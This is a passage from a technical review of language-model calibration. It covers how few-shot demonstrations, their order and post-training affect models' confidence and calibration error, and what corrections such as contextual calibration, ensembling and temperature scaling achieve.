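| String probability, HotpotQA | 29.8% | 47.6% | 68.1% |

To check that code-davinci-002 didn't do better merely because it was more accurate overall, they also drew subsets of Natural Questions on which each method got exactly 35.0% right. Among the most confident tenth of answers, 59.2% were right for DPR-BERT, compared with 82.5% for code-davinci-002 when confidence was measured by string probability and 70.5% when it was measured by agreement.

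Si and colleagues take this as a sign that better calibration is useful, but the test measures discrimination, because it uses only the order of the confidences. On HotpotQA, string probability had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast, yet the tenth of answers with the highest string probability were right more than twice as often as average. On Natural Questions, agreement had the lower ECE, but the top tenth by string probability was more accurate than the top tenth by agreement. One likely reason is that all ten samples agreed on many questions, so agreement could not rank those questions. Later work such as *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 80 models, scores calibration and discrimination separately.

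A user who can have a person check doubtful answers may need little more than a good ranking of answers by confidence. But the ranking doesn't give the probability that a particular answer is right. To find a confidence threshold above which 80% of answers are right, the user would first have to test the model on similar questions with known answers.

### Which GPT-3 the larger evaluations measured

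The name "GPT-3" covers several kinds of model. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models, ten of them from OpenAI. Four of these were the base models davinci (175 billion parameters), curie, babbage and ada. OpenAI had trained another four, text-davinci-002 and three smaller text models, to follow instructions. The other two, including code-davinci-002, were code models, which Liang and colleagues don't count as instruction-tuned. The code-davinci-002 results may therefore still reflect pretraining, but on a different mix of text from GPT-3's.

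The sizes of the smaller GPT-3 versions are uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues list ada, babbage and curie at 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, while Liang and colleagues list them at 0.35, 1.3 and 6.7 billion. Both give 175 billion for davinci. Any trend in calibration with model size across the GPT-3 family would therefore depend on which list is right.

Liang and colleagues used up to five demonstrations in each prompt and calculated ECE with ten bins of equal size. The relation between accuracy and calibration depended on the task. On OpenBookQA, a test of common-sense knowledge, more accurate models were better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, more accurate models had larger calibration errors, with a correlation above 0.85.

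On HellaSwag, text-davinci-002 had an accuracy of 81.5% and an ECE of 0.286. This model is instruction-tuned, so the result isn't evidence about the calibration of base GPT-3. Overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers (0.185), so at least a third of the ECE must have come from underconfidence. If other accurate models were also underconfident, that would explain why calibration error rose with accuracy on this test.

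The answer format had a large effect too. Liang and colleagues compared formats on six models, which did not include GPT-3. On HellaSwag, OPT, a Meta model with 175 billion parameters like GPT-3, got 79.1% right when the researchers scored each continuation in a separate prompt, but only 30.2% when they listed the options together and asked for a letter. Scoring the continuations separately also gave the lower calibration error for all six models. On other tests, the best format varied with the model.

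The choice of demonstrations affected how well base GPT-3 answered questions. On a version of Natural Questions that supplies a passage containing the answer, davinci had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with three different sets of demonstrations. F1 measures how many words a model's answer shares with the reference answer. Because answer quality varied this much, a single prompt is unlikely to give a dependable estimate of few-shot calibration.

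The calibration curves that Kadavath and colleagues published for BIG Bench's multiple-choice tasks come from their own models, not GPT-3.

### Why the verdicts differ

The verdict that GPT-3 was uncalibrated and the more favourable one come from very different tests.

| | MMLU (2020) | Factual questions (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | davinci, a base model | code-davinci-002, a later code model |
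| Answer | One of four letters | Free text |
| Confidence | Probability of the letter | Length-adjusted string probability, or agreement among ten samples |
| Main measure | Gap between average confidence and accuracy in each subject | ECE over each dataset |
| Standard | Accuracy in the subject | ECE of a supervised system |

The two papers' conclusions differ more than their numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues judged GPT-3 against perfect calibration and emphasised its worst subject, while Si and colleagues compared code-davinci-002 with DPR-BERT and called its calibration better but "still imperfect". With string probability, code-davinci-002's ECEs on Natural Questions and HotpotQA were 0.189 and 0.250, about as large as the errors that led Hendrycks and colleagues to call GPT-3 "uncalibrated". By an absolute standard, code-davinci-002 would count as well calibrated only on TriviaQA, where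 its ECE was 0.038.

The choice of questions can therefore change how well calibrated a model appears, even when the model and the method of measuring its confidence stay the same. Easy questions limit how overconfident a model can be, since its average confidence can't exceed 100%. But code-davinci-002 had an accuracy of 73.8% on TriviaQA, so it could have been overconfident by as much as 26 percentage points, and this limit alone doesn't explain its low ECE there.

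Calibration results can also depend heavily on how confidence is measured. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compares stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among samples in recent models. In one set of results for gpt-oss-20b, accuracy was always 40.1%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from about 0.18 to 0.52 depending on the measure of confidence. That range is wider than the difference between code-davinci-002's ECEs on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

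The theory of local loss optimality is also consistent with different findings about calibration, because it predicts calibration only on questions and formats that resemble the training data. A bare list of options followed by "Answer:" may have been less familiar to GPT-3 than the same prompt preceded by five solved questions. The fall in the largest gap from 24 to 14 points fits this explanation. But the solved questions also raised accuracy, which could by itself have improved calibration if the model was overconfident without them.

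The comparison can't show whether code-davinci-002 was better calibrated than davinci, because the two studies also used different questions and measured confidence differently. Neither study gave both models the same questions and measured their confidence in the same way.

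## Experiments on the few-shot prompt

Demonstrations narrowed the largest gaps between GPT-3's confidence and accuracy on MMLU, but the ECE of code-davinci-002 went up and down as Si and colleagues added examples. Other researchers have changed only the prompt, using the same model and questions, and their results show how much of a model's confidence can come from the demonstrations and their order.

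### How demonstrations change the probabilities

The next-token distribution depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so demonstrations can change it without changing the weights. Suppose a prompt contains the review "Subpar acting" with the label "Negative", then "Beautiful film" with the label "Positive", and ends with the review "Amazing" and the word "Sentiment:". The model is then far more likely to continue with "Positive" or "Negative" than with other words. Without the two demonstrations, it could continue in many ways. The effect lasts only while the demonstrations are in the prompt.

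*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how demonstrations changed the confidence of LLaMA-30B, a Meta base model with about 30 billion parameters. On AGNews, a test in which the model sorts news articles into four topics, its average confidence was 0.21 with no demonstrations, 0.82 with one and 0.87 with eight. With no demonstrations, some of the probability must have gone to words other than the four topic names, because otherwise the top name would always have had at least 0.25. A single demonstration was enough to make the model concentrate on the labels, and further ones changed its confidence much less.

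### How much GPT-3's accuracy depended on the prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested three versions of GPT-3, which they list at 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, and GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. They set the models eleven tasks:

- six classification tests, covering film reviews (SST-2), types of question (TREC), news topics (AGNews), encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) and whether one passage implies another (CB and RTE);
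- LAMA, in which the model completes facts, such as where a person was born;
- four extraction tasks, in which it picks out an airline, a departure date, a film director or a film genre from a sentence.

The main results come from prompts with zero, one, four and eight demonstrations, with five random sets of demonstrations for each task. Some experiments used up to 16 demonstrations.

Changing only the order of the demonstrations could greatly affect the model's accuracy. With four film reviews in the prompt, the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, depending on their order. In another example, a prompt with one negative review followed by one positive review gave 88.5% accuracy, and swapping the two gave 51.3%.

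The choice of demonstrations also mattered, even for the largest version. With four demonstrations, its accuracy on AGNews averaged 61.0%, with a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points across the five sets. On CB, the standard deviation was 19.4 points. Adding demonstrations did not reliably improve accuracy. The smallest version's accuracy on DBPedia fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, and results still varied widely with 16. Zhao and colleagues also wrote 15 prompt formats for the film reviews. Some formats had higher average accuracy than others, but accuracy still depended on the choice of demonstrations in all ten formats they plotted.

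### Three biases towards particular answers

Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to three biases that make some answers more likely whatever the question is.

Majority label bias makes GPT-3 favour labels that are frequent in the prompt. If most of the demonstrations are positive reviews, it answers "Positive" too often. With only one demonstration, it often repeats that label, which explains the drop on DBPedia. The bias also affects factual questions. When a LAMA prompt contained four solved examples, 50.2% of the smallest version's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.

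Recency bias makes the model favour labels near the end of the prompt, and it can do so even when another label is more common. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time. On LAMA, it gave the first demonstration's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth's 16.1 points too often.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to favour words that are frequent in its pretraining text. DBPedia has 14 equally common topics, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between how common a topic's name is on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67. This tendency lowers log loss in pretraining, because common words are more likely in ordinary text, but the label frequencies in a classification test need not match those word frequencies.

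The biases distort confidence as well as accuracy. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a high probability of being positive. Zhao and colleagues found that raising the threshold for "Positive" from the usual 50% to 68% would have made the model right 94% of the time. So the model could tell good reviews from bad ones, but a review to which it gave a 60% probability of "Positive" was usually negative.

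### Contextual calibration

Their correction, contextual calibration, estimates the bias of a prompt and divides it out. It needs no labelled data beyond the demonstrations:

1. Keep the demonstrations and the format, but put "N/A" where the question would go.
2. Record the probability of each label, scaled so that the labels add up to one.
3. Repeat this with an empty string and with a placeholder for a missing word, and average the three results.
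4. For a real question, divide each label's probability by its average from step 3 and choose the label with the highest result.

The reasoning is that an input without content gives no grounds for choosing any label, so a preference must come from the prompt or from pretraining. Suppose "N/A" gets 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, while a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4. The corrected scores are

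positive: 0.6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.86, negative: 0.4 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1.33,

so the answer flips to negative. The model gave this review a lower probability of being positive than it gave to no review at all. With two labels, the correction amounts to moving the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 70%.

A biased prompt can also change which answers look most certain, and so make confidence a worse guide to which answers to trust. With the same "N/A" result, a review scored 65% positive looks more certain than one scored 45% positive, which is only 55% negative. After the correction, with the scores scaled to add up to one, both reviews are negative, the first at 56% and the second at 74%, so the second now looks more certain.

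The authors give the largest gain in accuracy as 30.0 percentage points, although their own results include bigger ones.

| Test and GPT-3 version | Demonstrations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, 175 billion | 0 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| DBPedia, 2.7 billion | 1 | 25.9% | 61.6% |
| AGNews, 175 billion | 0 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| SST-2, 2.7 billion | 8 | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| SST-2, 175 billion | 8 | 95.6% | 95.3% |
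| RTE, 175 billion | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| LAMA, 175 billion | 8 | 63.8% | 63.6% |

The correction also made results more stable. On AGNews with four demonstrations, the largest version's standard deviation fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. But the correction barely helped that version on RTE, on LAMA once the prompt contained demonstrations, or on SST-2 where accuracy was already above 90%. On RTE the model was not far above chance, so its errors probably came more from the difficulty of the task than from a preference for one label. On one extraction task, the correction lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 95.5%.

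The choice of content-free input affects accuracy. On SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." No input is perfectly neutral, so the experimenters average over three inputs.

### Why this doesn't make confidence match accuracy

Zhao and colleagues use "calibrate" in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale before putting anything on it. They state in a footnote that this goal differs from matching confidence to accuracy. All of their results measure accuracy.

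A model can pass the "N/A" test and still be badly overconfident. Suppose it assigns 50% to each label when the input is "N/A", assigns 95% to one label on every real review, and is right 80% of the time. Contextual calibration divides both labels' probabilities by the same number, so the predictions don't change and the ECE stays at 0.15.

The method also leaves open how to compute the corrected probabilities, because the scores in the example, 0.86 and 1.33, don't add up to one. Dividing each by their sum gives 61% for negative. The formula in *Calibrate Before Use* exponentiates the scores first, which gives 62%. For a review that the model rated 100% positive, simple division gives 100% and the paper's formula gives 81%. Both calculations always choose the same label, so an accuracy test can't show which probabilities are better.

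Equal probabilities for "N/A" are the wrong target when some labels are much more common than others. If 95% of the messages that reach a filter are harmless, a calibrated model with no information about a message should give "harmless" a probability of about 95%. Contextual calibration would remove that preference as a bias.

### Calibration error as demonstrations are added

Zhang and colleagues measured ECE directly in LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They used 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 demonstrations, drew new ones at random for each test question, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the ECE of the 30-billion-parameter model.

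| Test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Accuracy, 0 to 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.112 | 0.080 | 60.7% to 96.4% |
| CB | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.216 | 0.192 | 0.181 | 50.0% to 79.6% |
| RTE | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.058 | 67.2% to 75.2% |
| AGNews | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 37.0% to 85.5% |
| Strategy QA | 0.204 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.152 | 45.0% to 66.5% |
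| Commonsense QA | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.290 | 0.283 | 0.289 | 35.6% to 65.3% |
| OpenBook QA | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.191 | 38.6% to 66.2% |

In their summary, calibration error rises with the first few demonstrations and then falls. The SST-2 results fit this well. On CB and OpenBook QA, the error falls after its peak but stays far above where it started, and on Commonsense QA it hardly falls at all. On AGNews, the error instead drops sharply at the first demonstration and changes little afterwards. The summary therefore holds for only some of the tests, and eight demonstrations do not guarantee a low ECE.

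On SST-2, the early rise in ECE is mainly due to underconfidence. The first demonstration raised accuracy from 60.7% to 93.0%, but confidence didn't rise as much. At that accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 0.070 of the ECE of 0.163, so the rest must be underconfidence.

The last three tests in the table require reasoning. Their demonstrations included written explanations, so the models also wrote explanations before answering. With four demonstrations, the models were consistently overconfident on these tests. The theory of local loss optimality does not predict calibration in this setting.

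Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because the paper's figures don't always agree. For CB without demonstrations, it lists an average confidence of 0.19 and an accuracy of 50%, which would imply an ECE of at least 0.31, but it reports an ECE of 0.069. These figures may come from different runs or from different ways of scaling the label probabilities.

To find out what makes demonstrations useful, Zhang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model repetitive prompts on SST-2. They found that variety among the examples helped but length alone did not. Eight different demonstrations produced 95.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.064, while one labelled review repeated eight times produced 82.0% and 0.111. When they repeated the review but gave its label only once, accuracy was 60.7% and ECE was 0.219, a worse result than with a single unrepeated demonstration.

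More demonstrations can also lower ECE without lowering the model's confidence in its wrong answers. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that extra demonstrations lowered ECE but not MacroCE, which measures calibration error separately for right and wrong answers and averages the two. The paper suggests that demonstrations help with questions the model can answer, but may also raise its confidence on questions it can't.

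### Newer models and longer prompts

Recent models still have large calibration errors with few-shot prompts. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, tested three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks such as detecting abusive comments and deciding when to use a software tool. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the average ECE ranged from 0.102 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.257 for Phi-4-mini. Accuracy usually rose with the number of demonstrations, while ECE improved only mildly on average and sometimes got worse. Choosing demonstrations similar to the question helped more, lowering Phi-4-mini's average ECE to 0.183. At least three of the four models had been through post-training, so these errors don't show how well base models are calibrated.

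Modern context windows allow hundreds of demonstrations. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Unveiled*, tried this with three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. As they added demonstrations, accuracy generally rose and the entropy of the answers (how widely the model spreads its probability) fell. On easy tasks, such as sorting news, the first few examples produced most of the change. On puzzles about the order of objects, little changed until the prompt had several hundred examples. As in the LLaMA experiment, repeating the same few examples didn't have the same effect as adding new ones.

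They report that uncertainty remained a good predictor of errors, as measured by AUROC, but they did not measure calibration. AUROC measures only how well uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones. If confidence rises from 60% to 90% while accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, the model has become more accurate but also overconfident.

The order of the demonstrations still matters, though usually less than in the most extreme cases with GPT-3. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, and open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They drew ten sets of demonstrations for each task and tried each set in ten orders. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 across sets. For GPT-5-nano, the standard deviation was slightly larger across orders (2.3 points) than across sets (2.0).

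It is hard to say how much of this is progress. In the 2021 experiments, the largest GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across sets of eight AGNews demonstrations. The newer models averaged 2.8 on the same test, but most of them are far smaller than the largest GPT-3, and the smallest GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 7.8.

Recency bias also persists in at least one current application. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) uses few-shot prompts to detect illicit advertising, and its rate of false alarms changed markedly depending on whether the last demonstration was illicit or harmless. With two labels, sensitivity to order fell quickly as the number of demonstrations grew, but grouping 32 or more demonstrations by label gave lower accuracy than mixing them.

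*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that balancing the labels in the demonstrations, so that each answer option appears equally often, can increase bias towards certain options in models with fewer than a trillion parameters. Larger models and models that reason at length before answering had much less of this bias to begin with.

### Combining answers from several prompts

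If a probability depends on an arbitrary choice of prompt, an experimenter can try several prompts and combine the results. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, call this self-ensembling, because all the answers come from one model. They used Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model with 783 million parameters, and put three demonstrations in each prompt. They varied the demonstrations, the wording of the instructions, or both, and compared three ways of combining the results:

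- a majority vote, with the average confidence of the prompts that agreed with it;
- the mean probability of each label over all the prompts;
- the maximum probability of each label over all the prompts, scaled so that the labels add up to one.

If one prompt gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, averaging across the prompts gives 0.65 and 0.35. Taking each label's maximum instead gives 0.9 and 0.6, which become 0.60 and 0.40 when scaled to sum to 1.

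Taking the maximum gave the lowest calibration errors. When the experimenters varied both demonstrations and instructions on a test of political manifestos, taking the maximum lowered the ECE from 0.476 to 0.193. On a hate speech test, the ECE fell from 0.271 to 0.160. The majority vote slightly raised both errors. Answer quality changed little on hate speech and got somewhat worse on manifestos. Li, Zhou and colleagues report an average ECE reduction of 43% across all their methods, including fine-tuning. This figure appears to compare each method with its best ensemble, so a user who had to choose an ensemble in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

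The maximum pulls probabilities towards each other whenever the prompts disagree. This helps an overconfident model but would harm an underconfident one, such as LLaMA-30B on SST-2.

Some of the paper's other figures are doubtful. It reports that Flan-T5 has an ECE of 0.915 on SST-2 with 95% accuracy. The model would have to be right almost every time with a confidence near zero, but its reported log loss of 0.135 implies that it usually gave the right answer a high probability. The result on RTE has a similar problem. The paper leaves both tests out of the full ensembling comparison, so the 43% doesn't depend on them. It also reports that adding demonstrations to the prompt clearly lowered the ECE on only two of seven tests.

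### Later corrections

Most successors to contextual calibration still aim to improve accuracy, mainly by replacing the "N/A" input with a better way to estimate the bias. *Batch Calibration*, by Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), estimates the bias from the model's outputs on a batch of real questions. It reports better accuracy than earlier corrections on more than ten language and image tasks, using Google's PaLM 2 models and CLIP, an image model. *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration* (2024) instead trains a small linear correction, which made accuracy depend less on the choice of demonstrations.

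*Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (2024) introduced In-Context Calibration, which estimates the bias from the demonstrations themselves. The paper also found that the original method, contextual calibration, did worse than no correction when arbitrary numbers replaced the label names and the model had to learn what the numbers meant from the demonstrations.

Removing label bias can raise the ECE. When Dhar and colleagues applied In-Context Calibration to Phi-4-mini with random demonstrations, its average ECE rose from 0.257 to 0.278. Averaging over five orderings of the demonstrations lowered it to 0.214, which is still high.

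Methods that check confidence against known answers did much better. The demonstrations come with correct labels, and as the model reads the prompt, it produces a prediction for each demonstration from the ones before it, which a program can compare with the label. Temperature scaling uses these comparisons to fit one number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. CalibFormer, a small network that Dhar and colleagues trained on three other language models and ten other tasks, takes in the sequence of confidences and whether each prediction was correct, and estimates the probability that the next answer is right.

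| Model | ECE without correction | With temperature scaling | With CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four of the eight tasks) | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

Temperature scaling alone achieves much of the improvement, which suggests that these models' overconfidence is fairly uniform. It helped LLaMA-2-7B much less in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, even with separate labelled data. On SST-2, its best version lowered the average ECE only from 0.099 to 0.077. Scaling-binning, which also sorts the adjusted confidences into bins and gives each bin a single value, lowered it to 0.010.

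### Reading a few-shot probability

Suppose a few-shot prompt returns 90% "Positive" for a review. This is the probability of a label word after one particular text, and part of it may have nothing to do with the review. A user can check by replacing the review with "N/A". If "Positive" then gets 50%, the evidence for it comes from the review. If it gets 85%, most of the 90% comes from the prompt, and the corrected probability is only about 61% after rescaling the two labels to add up to one. Reordering the demonstrations is another easy check, and an answer that changes with their order deserves little trust, whatever its probability.

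Neither check shows that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. Testing that requires questions with known answers, and one prompt contains too few demonstrations. If the model predicts seven of eight correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 47% to nearly 100%. CalibFormer overcomes this limit only by learning typical patterns of error from other models and tasks. With 100 labelled questions that the model answers with about 90% confidence, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 90% from 75%. The result applies to that prompt and kind of question, so a user who changes the demonstrations, their order or the format should test again.

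## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

Post-training can change a model's confidence as much as a prompt can. In several model families, researchers have found that base models are usually well calibrated on questions they answer directly, while their post-trained versions are usually overconfident. How overconfident they become depends on the kind of post-training, and simple corrections can often remove much of the calibration error.

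### Questions with lettered options

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made the best-known measurements of base models. They tested four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens. The questions, all with lettered options, came from BIG Bench, MMLU, TruthfulQA and two tests of reasoning and reading.

The largest models were well calibrated when the answer options were lettered. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none. The lettered format avoided the problem of paraphrases, which affects BIG Bench's default format because its answers can take several tokens.

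The large models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, though the theory of local loss optimality gives little reason to expect this. Perhaps a popular myth looks like a typical wrong quiz option when it is listed beside the correct answer, while a model asked the same question without options is more likely to repeat the myth.

Making "none of the above" the last option worsened calibration. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and 20 demonstrations didn't help. Some of the harm may come from questions that became ambiguous, although Kadavath and colleagues consider the change sensible for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

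They also turned the BIG Bench questions into true-or-false questions, using the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. The largest model was well calibrated on these, except for overconfidence when its probabilities were near 0% or 100%.

### Judging its own answers

It is harder for a model to judge its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, school mathematics, programming tasks and a test of predicting a passage's last word. They measured P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being right. Without demonstrations, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, but 20 demonstrations made it reasonably well calibrated. The demonstrations improved the calibration of the probabilities more than their ranking, as measured by AUROC.

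The task is difficult partly because the answers a model samples are ones it already rates as plausible. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. Showing a model five of its own answers before asking it to judge one of them helped with short answers, but less with programs and worked mathematical solutions.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models on trivia questions alone to estimate P(IK), the probability of answering a question correctly. The estimates were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often not on other tasks. On arithmetic, the largest model ranked questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. On the last-word test, its estimates were uniformly low and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always estimating 50%. Training on the last-word test, arithmetic and programming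 as well as trivia lowered the last-word Brier score to 0.108.

### A single temperature for a model trained on human feedback

In a short additional experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested versions of their models that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. These looked very badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

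To apply this temperature, the experimenters divide the logits by 2.5, which is the same as raising each probability to the power of 1 ÷ 2.5 and rescaling the results to add up to one. If a model gives one of four options 95% and splits the rest equally, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the 95% to about 63%. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

This suggests that human-feedback training exaggerated the base model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways adjusting the temperature can't correct.

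### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plots the calibration of the base and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU. The base model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007, and the post-trained model's was 0.074, about ten times as large.

The plots include the probabilities of all four letters, not only the one the model chose, and this can make overconfidence look smaller. Suppose a model gives its chosen letter almost 100% and is right 86% of the time. Its chosen letters are overconfident by 14 percentage points. The other three letters get almost 0%, but each is right about 4.7% of the time. The average gap over all four letters is therefore

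(14 + 4.7 + 4.7 + 4.7) ÷ 4 ≈ 7 points.

GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU was 86.4%. If its accuracy on the subset was similar, and OpenAI calculated the ECE over all four letters, a model that was certain of every answer would have about the same ECE as the post-trained model, 0.074. The post-trained model's calibration error may therefore be more serious than it seems from the ECE alone.

A loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain why the model's probabilities became less reliable after post-training. OpenAI found that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and that post-training greatly improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

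OpenAI didn't publish the number of questions in the subset, how it chose them, the model's accuracy on them or the number of predictions in each bin. It also didn't plot the stages of post-training separately, so the comparison doesn't show whether supervised training or reinforcement learning worsened calibration. Without details of the training data, outsiders can't relate the base model's low ECE to the number of epochs.

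In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's confidence was also more reliable than that of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers that GPT-4 gave with an average confidence of 96%, 93% were right, compared with 55% of GPT-3.5's answers at a similar confidence.

### Calibration during pretraining

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, followed calibration through pretraining with Pythia, a set of eight open base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, throughout training. Zhu and colleagues compared all eight sizes and tested checkpoints of the version with 1.4 billion parameters. They used three tests:

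- predicting a token in held-out text from the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia;
- predicting the first token of a name or other entity in Wikipedia text;
- answering MMLU questions after five demonstrations.

| Test | Effect of model size | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Pile text | ECE below 0.1 at every size, with little change | ECE fell early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising |
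| Wikipedia entities | Larger models were more accurate and better calibrated | Accuracy rose from almost zero, and calibration improved |
| MMLU | ECE fell steadily, with accuracy barely above chance | ECE fell until the last checkpoint, with accuracy barely rising |

The MMLU results show how calibration can improve without a model becoming more useful. As Pythia models grew, their confidence moved into a lower and narrower range, closer to their accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more aware of their limits. But a model that spread its probability almost evenly over the four answer choices would produce the same result, even if its confidence were no higher on the questions it answered correctly.

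They repeated the comparison of sizes with four other families. Calibration improved steadily with size in LLaMA-2, FLAN-T5 and OPT, but LLaMA had exceptions.

This paper describes 1,000 training steps as "1 epoch", which could mislead readers interested in epochs. Each Pythia step processes about two million tokens, so 1,000 steps cover about two billion, less than 1% of the roughly 300 billion tokens in the Pile. The full run of 143,000 steps is about one pass over the data, or one and a half passes for the Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version. Taken literally, the paper's wording would mean that Pythia went through its data 143 times and became better calibrated for most of that time.

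Pythia's ECE on MMLU rose at the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest that overfitting might be the cause but didn't test it. Repeated data is an unlikely explanation if Pythia was still on its first pass through its training data. With accuracy so close to chance, a small change in how often the model chose certain answer letters could also have raised the ECE.

### Calibration after instruction tuning

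Zhu and colleagues switched from Pythia to LLaMA-7B, a Meta base model, to study post-training, so their results don't compare Pythia before and after post-training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions paired with responses. Some of these pairs came from people, and some came from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 pairs that an OpenAI model had generated.

Instruction tuning made calibration worse, and generated data worsened it more than human data did. The effects were consistent across all three tests, and accuracy generally stayed stable. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, limited the loss of calibration. Reinforcement learning from human feedback after instruction tuning roughly preserved calibration.

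These results suggest that supervised training, as well as reinforcement learning, can harm calibration. Instruction tuning minimises log loss, as pretraining does, but on a different and much smaller set of texts, so a model can lower its loss on Alpaca's responses while its probabilities become less accurate on Wikipedia text or exam questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more diverse instruction data might help.

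### Calibration when models answer in their own words

These comparisons all used single-token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues instead measured semantic calibration. In November 2025 they reported more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA contain factual questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition problems. Each prompt included five solved examples in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a complete sentence, or, for mathematics only, written-out reasoning followed by an answer.

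The experimenters drew 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1, which samples from the model's unmodified distribution. They grouped the responses by meaning and took the largest group's share as the confidence. A model evenly split between two answers would show an average confidence of about 56% with 50 samples and 62% with ten. They scored calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that behaves much like ECE with bins five percentage points wide.

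Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a full sentence. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters and for the difficult questions in SimpleQA. One exception was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, which had a high calibration error when it answered GSM8K questions in full sentences.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated on the same datasets, and most of these were overconfident. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the prompts for post-trained models contained explicit formatting instructions. Most developers combine several kinds of post-training, so comparing the base and final versions can't show which kind caused the change in calibration.

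Three models based on Mistral-7B offer a cleaner comparison: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses to train a model to favour the better one. The model was significantly miscalibrated after DPO, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated.

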